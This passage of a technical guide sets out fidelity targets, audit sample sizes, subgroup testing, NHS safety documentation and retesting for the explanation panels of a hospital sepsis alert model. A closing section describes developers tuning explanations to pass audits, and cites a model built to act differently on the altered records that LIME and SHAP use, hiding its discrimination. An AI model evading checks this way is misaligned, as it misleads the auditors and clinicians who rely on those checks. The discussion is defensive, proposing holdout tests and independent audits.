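| Limit | An error of at most 3 points for one reason and 5 for all together; fewer than 5% of displayed panels fail; reasons missing from at most 20% of alerts | The replay matches all 20 recorded outputs; every named cause, alone or in a stated combination, changes whether an alert appears; no listed alternative is left untested |
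| Time limit | Reasons appear within 5 seconds of the alert, 99% of the time | Preliminary finding within 10 days; further tests add less than 8 weeks |
| Confidence | 95%, from a random sample of alerts | No percentage; the report states what remains uncertain |
| On failure | Show the alert without reasons; if the whole panel fails its audit, switch the reasons off | Report the cause as possible, not as established |
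| Owner | A named clinician responsible for software safety | The review lead, with an engineer who didn't build the model |
| Next review | After every relevant change, and at least every six months | When new evidence appears, and after the repair |

The 3-point limit is based on the explanation method's random error. After 400 queries the standard error is about 1 point, so sampling alone can easily produce an error of 2 points, and rounding can add nearly 1 more. A tighter limit would reject panels because of noise. For three reasons combined, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the same allowance for sampling and rounding gives a limit of roughly 5 points.

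Patient A's "fast breathing, 9 points" could therefore be worth from 6 to 12 points. Without it, the score would be between 52 and 58, below the alert threshold of 60. The ward should also list only reasons worth at least 6 points, so that every listed reason has a real effect of at least 3 points.

The 5% limit starts from the decision model. In that model, if reading does harm of 0.2, a panel shown only with alerts breaks even when 66% of its explanations are faithful. That figure assumes that faithful explanations raise the rejection of false alarms by 30 percentage points, which may be far too optimistic. If at least 95% of explanations are faithful, the ward would still break even with an increase of only about 16 points.

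The nurse has one minute, which limits how long the software can take. Counting breaths takes 30 seconds, reading the panel about 10, and deciding and picking up the phone perhaps 15. That leaves 5 seconds for the software, which needs less than half a second, so the rest is a margin for slow networks.

For the review, a ten-day deadline gives the manufacturer a chance to include the preliminary finding in its first report to a regulator. The team would have to run its replay well before three weeks, when Patient B's review began with a meeting. The eight-week figure comes from the earlier comparison of a quick review with a slower, more accurate one.

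### When to withhold the reasons

The software can check a panel before displaying it by resetting the listed reasons to normal one at a time and rerunning the model after each change. Checking three reasons takes three extra runs, or about three milliseconds. Patient A's panel would fail because it implies that a normal lactate result would lower the score by 21 points, but the score actually falls by 3.

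The ward should then hide the whole list. If the software deleted only lactate, the list would still show a fast heart rate and fast breathing. Both findings are true, but the nurse would take them for the main reasons for the alert and would not see that a colleague's decision to order a test contributed most. The screen could instead show the score, the share of such alerts that are true, and "Reasons unavailable: assess the patient as usual."

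A correctly computed Shapley value can also fail this check, as both values would in the alert with two sufficient reasons. Withholding that panel is right because a nurse would misread it. If many panels fail this way, the developer should display the result of the reset itself or show the two inputs as a pair.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, in which the system withholds the prediction as well as the explanation:

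$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{abstain} & \text{if } Q(x,f,e)<\tau\\ \big(f(x),\,e(f,x)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for patient $x$, $e(f,x)$ is the explanation, $Q$ is a score for the explanation's quality and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score. The rule makes sense where an abstention sends the case to a person who examines it from the beginning. It would be dangerous on the ward, where staff can't tell a withheld alert from a low risk score. Suppose the software sends 1,000 alerts a year, 40% of them true, and a tenth of the explanations score below $\tau$. If explanations fail equally often for true and false alerts, withholding both the alert and its explanation would suppress 40 true alerts a year, while withholding only the explanation would suppress none.

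The paper's algorithm learns to assess quality from annotated explanations. If the annotators judged explanations by reading them, the algorithm would learn to pass plausible ones, including "high lactate".

Nurses may see an alert differently when the panel of reasons is missing, so the hospital should compare how often alerts with and without reasons turn out to be true. If the rates are similar, staff need to know that missing reasons don't suggest a false alarm. If alerts without reasons are true much less often, the screen should show their lower rate. EASA similarly wants user training to include procedures for handling the outputs of a system's monitoring.

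Explanations that arrive late should also stay off the screen, because the nurse may already be counting the patient's breaths. The software can store these explanations and show them on request. EASA lists time-critical situations among those in which an explanation can come afterwards, because the user does not need one in real time. It also says that users can learn beforehand how a system works and draw on that knowledge during operation, which it calls latent explainability. For example, a ward could teach its nurses that ordering a lactate test raises the score whatever the result, so they would not have to read about it at 02:10.

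### How many panels to test

The live check is quick and uses one normal value for each input. An audit of recorded alerts can be more thorough. An engineer tries several normal values, resets all the listed reasons at once, and checks that the panel described the patient's latest data. The audit covers only panels that staff saw and estimates how many bad ones the live check missed.

Suppose every panel in a random sample passes. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, the sample has to be large enough that

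$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05$$

For $p=5\%$, this requires 59 panels, because $0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485$. For $p=1\%$, it requires 299. Twenty passes would support only a rate below about 14%.

A plan that allows no failures often rejects good panels. If the true failure rate is 2%, well within the 5% limit, a sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of containing no failures. A plan with a larger sample can allow a few failures and still support the same claim.

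| Failures allowed | Panels needed to support a rate below 5% | Panels needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance of passing the 5% test if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 70% |

The ward has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose a team tests 59 panels, finds one failure, adds 34 more to reach 93, and passes the panel if there are no further failures. A panel with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time, instead of the 5% the team reports.

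These calculations also depend on how the team draws its sample:

- The sample must be random. Fifty-nine alerts from weekday mornings are weak evidence about nights, when different staff order different tests.
- The panels must be independent. A patient who stays above the threshold gets a new score every 15 minutes, and one fault may affect every panel in the series. If 59 panels came from only ten patients, and each patient's panels all passed or failed together, the evidence would be equivalent to ten passes. That supports a failure rate below about 26%. Taking one alert per patient avoids the problem.
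- The software must stay the same throughout. Passes from version 3.2 don't count towards version 3.3.
- The test must detect the fault. An audit that removed lactate by deleting the test would pass Patient A's panel every time, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

### Why subgroups need their own tests

A panel can meet the overall limit even if it fails badly for a small group. Suppose 5% of alerts concern patients on kidney dialysis, and half of their panels are wrong, while everyone else's are right. The overall failure rate is 2.5%, well under the limit. A random sample of 59 alerts would include about three for dialysis patients, and 22% of such samples would contain no wrong panels.

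*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. The explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients cite fever and heart rate instead, so doctors follow the model's wrong advice. Women get worse care because their explanations are less accurate, even though the model has the same fault for everyone.

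To check whether explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others, Dai and colleagues add small random changes to every input except the few that an explanation ranks highest, then measure how far the prediction shifts. A large shift means that the explanation missed something important. They then compare the average shift between groups. Across six explanation methods and three datasets, they found that gaps between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were among the methods more prone to these gaps.

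The ward should therefore choose its groups in advance, by age, sex, ethnicity, type of operation and whether important inputs are missing, and test a full sample from each. Five groups at 59 panels each require 295 panels. But if the true failure rate is 1% in every group, there is only a 5% chance that all five pass without a failure. Testing 181 panels per group and allowing up to four failures in each raises the chance that all five pass to 83%. Computing those 905 panels takes two and a half hours at ten seconds each. Finding 181 dialysis patients with alerts is harder, and the ward may have to pool records from several hospitals that use the same version. Until it has enough records, it can withhold the reasons for dialysis patients or mark them as untested.

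### Why a good average can't certify one case

Even a panel that passed a 299-case test could be wrong about Patient B. The test supports a failure rate below 1% among displayed alert panels, and Patient B never triggered an alert. Cases also reach the review team only after something has gone wrong, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose 1% of all panels are unfaithful, and cases with an unfaithful panel are 20 times as likely to end in a review. Then about 17% of the panels reviewers see would be unfaithful.

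The review specification therefore has no acceptable failure rate. The team tests the explanation of this case directly, and the sepsis model gives the same answer each time, so one run per change is enough. (For a language model, whose output varies, the team has to set a number of repeated runs and report the range of effects they support.)

The difficult part of the specification is the rule that no alternative may be left untested, since nobody can list every possible cause. The hospital can make the rule workable by fixing the minimum contents of the list:

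- every item in today's chart that the software lacked at the time;
- the top three inputs according to two different explanation methods;
- every change to the software, the threshold or ward procedure in the previous three months.

If engineers can switch ten candidates on or off in a replay, testing every combination takes about a second. Testing changes to ward procedure may instead require interviews or a comparison with earlier cases.

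For Patient B, a finding that met the specification might read: "Version 3.2 reproduced all 20 scores. Restoring the lactate result raises the 01:15 score from 43 to 65 and triggers an alert. No other candidate triggers an alert by itself. A normal lactate result would also have triggered one, so the model is responding mainly to the presence of the test. We don't know whether an alert would have changed the patient's care."

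If the team can't reproduce the scores, the cause stays "possible" until somebody finds the missing version or inputs. A possible cause can justify a temporary precaution, but retraining the model because of one would be risky.

### Hazard logs and safety cases

Hospitals in England could record both targets in the hazard log and clinical safety case they already keep. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and the controls against it, and the safety case sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable. Both documents come under two standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer, who would be a natural choice to take responsibility for the bedside target, and many hospitals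 have one too.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposed the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework in November 2025. The framework adds evidence from explanations to these documents at five checkpoints. The last column shows how the framework applies to the ward.

| Checkpoint | Document | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | "The panel may credit a lactate result with points that came from the test order" |
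| Validation and verification | Clinical risk management file | The audit plan, its results and the results for each subgroup |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | A timed test with nurses |
| Risk control | Clinical safety case | Both specifications and the rule for withholding reasons |
| Monitoring in use | Post-market surveillance plan | Monthly samples, the share of panels withheld and the triggers for a retest |

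The framework is a conceptual proposal by a single author, and nobody has tested it in a live NHS setting. Its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. An overall SHAP analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers log this as a hazard, add data and retrain the model. They use LIME to confirm that individual predictions match expected physiological reasoning, and file the results as validation evidence.

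That last check measures plausibility, and Patient A's panel would pass it. The ward should file intervention tests alongside such evidence. This is compatible with the framework, which treats explanations as corroborating evidence that can't replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework also calls for limits on how far explanations may drift over time but doesn't supply any.

The standards may soon change. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England focus groups in 2025 identified AI governance as a critical gap. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on both standards was due to close on September 11, 2026. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, but recent changes in the law allow future revisions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. Waiting for the revision could leave a hospital without a target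 for a long time, and a short specification written now would be easy to move into a new template.

### Testing the panel with nurses

An explanation panel can meet its fidelity target and still make decisions worse. Lago and colleagues treat usefulness as a separate criterion that only a study with clinicians can test, for instance by comparing their accuracy or speed on the same task with and without the explanation. They would run this study last, so that clinicians don't spend time on explanations that fail tests that take less effort.

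*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot study for the MHRA in which eight clinicians assessed ten patients' risk of a heart attack, first alone and then with a neural network's answer, its confidence and a LIME explanation. The clinicians switched to the AI's answer in five of the six cases where they had disagreed with it. Overall accuracy rose, but in one case they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. All the clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence. Because the answer, confidence level and explanation were shown together, the pilot can't show which of them changed the clinicians' minds. Clinicians in the project's workshops also warned that charts like those used in the pilot could be confusing and slow to read in a fast-paced setting.

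The ward's test should therefore compare an alert alone with an alert plus reasons, give nurses one minute, and include plenty of false alarms. It must be big enough to detect the 16-point improvement that the 5% limit relies on. If nurses reject 30% of false alarms when shown no reasons and 46% when shown reasons, the test needs about 140 decisions on false alarms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if each nurse judges several alerts, since one person's decisions tend to be alike. The ward should also count the true alerts that nurses dismiss, because a panel that made nurses more sceptical of every alert would also lead them to reject more false alarms.

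### Retesting after updates

A software update can leave a model's accuracy unchanged and still invalidate its explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes medical-imaging models that kept an AUC above 99% through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while their explanations began to highlight different parts of the anatomy for the same disease, even in cases the models diagnosed correctly. The paper concludes that accuracy and explanation stability need to be validated separately. Stability also depends on the explanation method, so a change of method should trigger a retest too.

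However, the ward shouldn't use stability as the pass mark. If developers retrain its model to rely less on test orders, a faithful panel for Patient A has to change. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, no single model did best on all three of fidelity, consistency and robustness to rewording. A sudden change in the panels is a good reason to investigate, but the ward still has to repeat the intervention tests to find out whether the new panels are right.

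The ward should retest after a new model version, a new explanation method, a change in how the software converts outputs to scores, or a new laboratory connection. It can keep a fixed set of old alerts to compare versions, but it also needs a fresh random sample, because developers may have used the old set while fixing faults.

Between updates, a small monthly sample can catch gradual changes. With 20 panels a month, the ward has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate has risen to 10%. If one failure triggers a full audit, a steady 1% failure rate will cause about two unnecessary audits a year, which seems acceptable for an automated test. The live check also provides a warning without extra testing. If the share of withheld panels jumps from 5% to 15% in a week, the model, the data or the patients have changed.

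### Explanations tuned to pass the test

Once a panel has to pass a test, developers have a reason to improve its results without improving what nurses learn from it. The easiest way is to withhold every difficult panel, so that none of the few still shown would fail. The 20% cap on missing reasons is meant to prevent this. The figure is a judgement, and a ward could defend a different one.

Developers could also pass the test by making claims too vague to be proved wrong. "Vital signs contributed to this score" is true of almost every patient. The ward can refuse such entries by requiring each one to name an input and give a number of points. Developers could also choose numbers that score well on the measure, such as zero points for both inputs in the alert with two sufficient reasons. The joint reset and the 6-point minimum for a listed reason make this harder, but the test could still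 miss an unlisted pair of inputs.

Developers can even adapt the model to the explanation method. Dai and colleagues cite research in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal that a model was deliberately discriminatory. The model applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the unrealistic altered records that those methods use to test it. A hospital is unlikely to meet deliberate deception, but a developer who trains a model until its explanations score well could produce a milder version of the same problem by accident.

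The hospital can protect itself by keeping some test records from the developer and having someone else run the audit. The altered records should look like those of real patients. Keeping back a measure that the developer hasn't optimised also helps. If a new version of the panel does better on the agreed test but worse on the private measure, the hospital should examine individual panels by hand before accepting the update.
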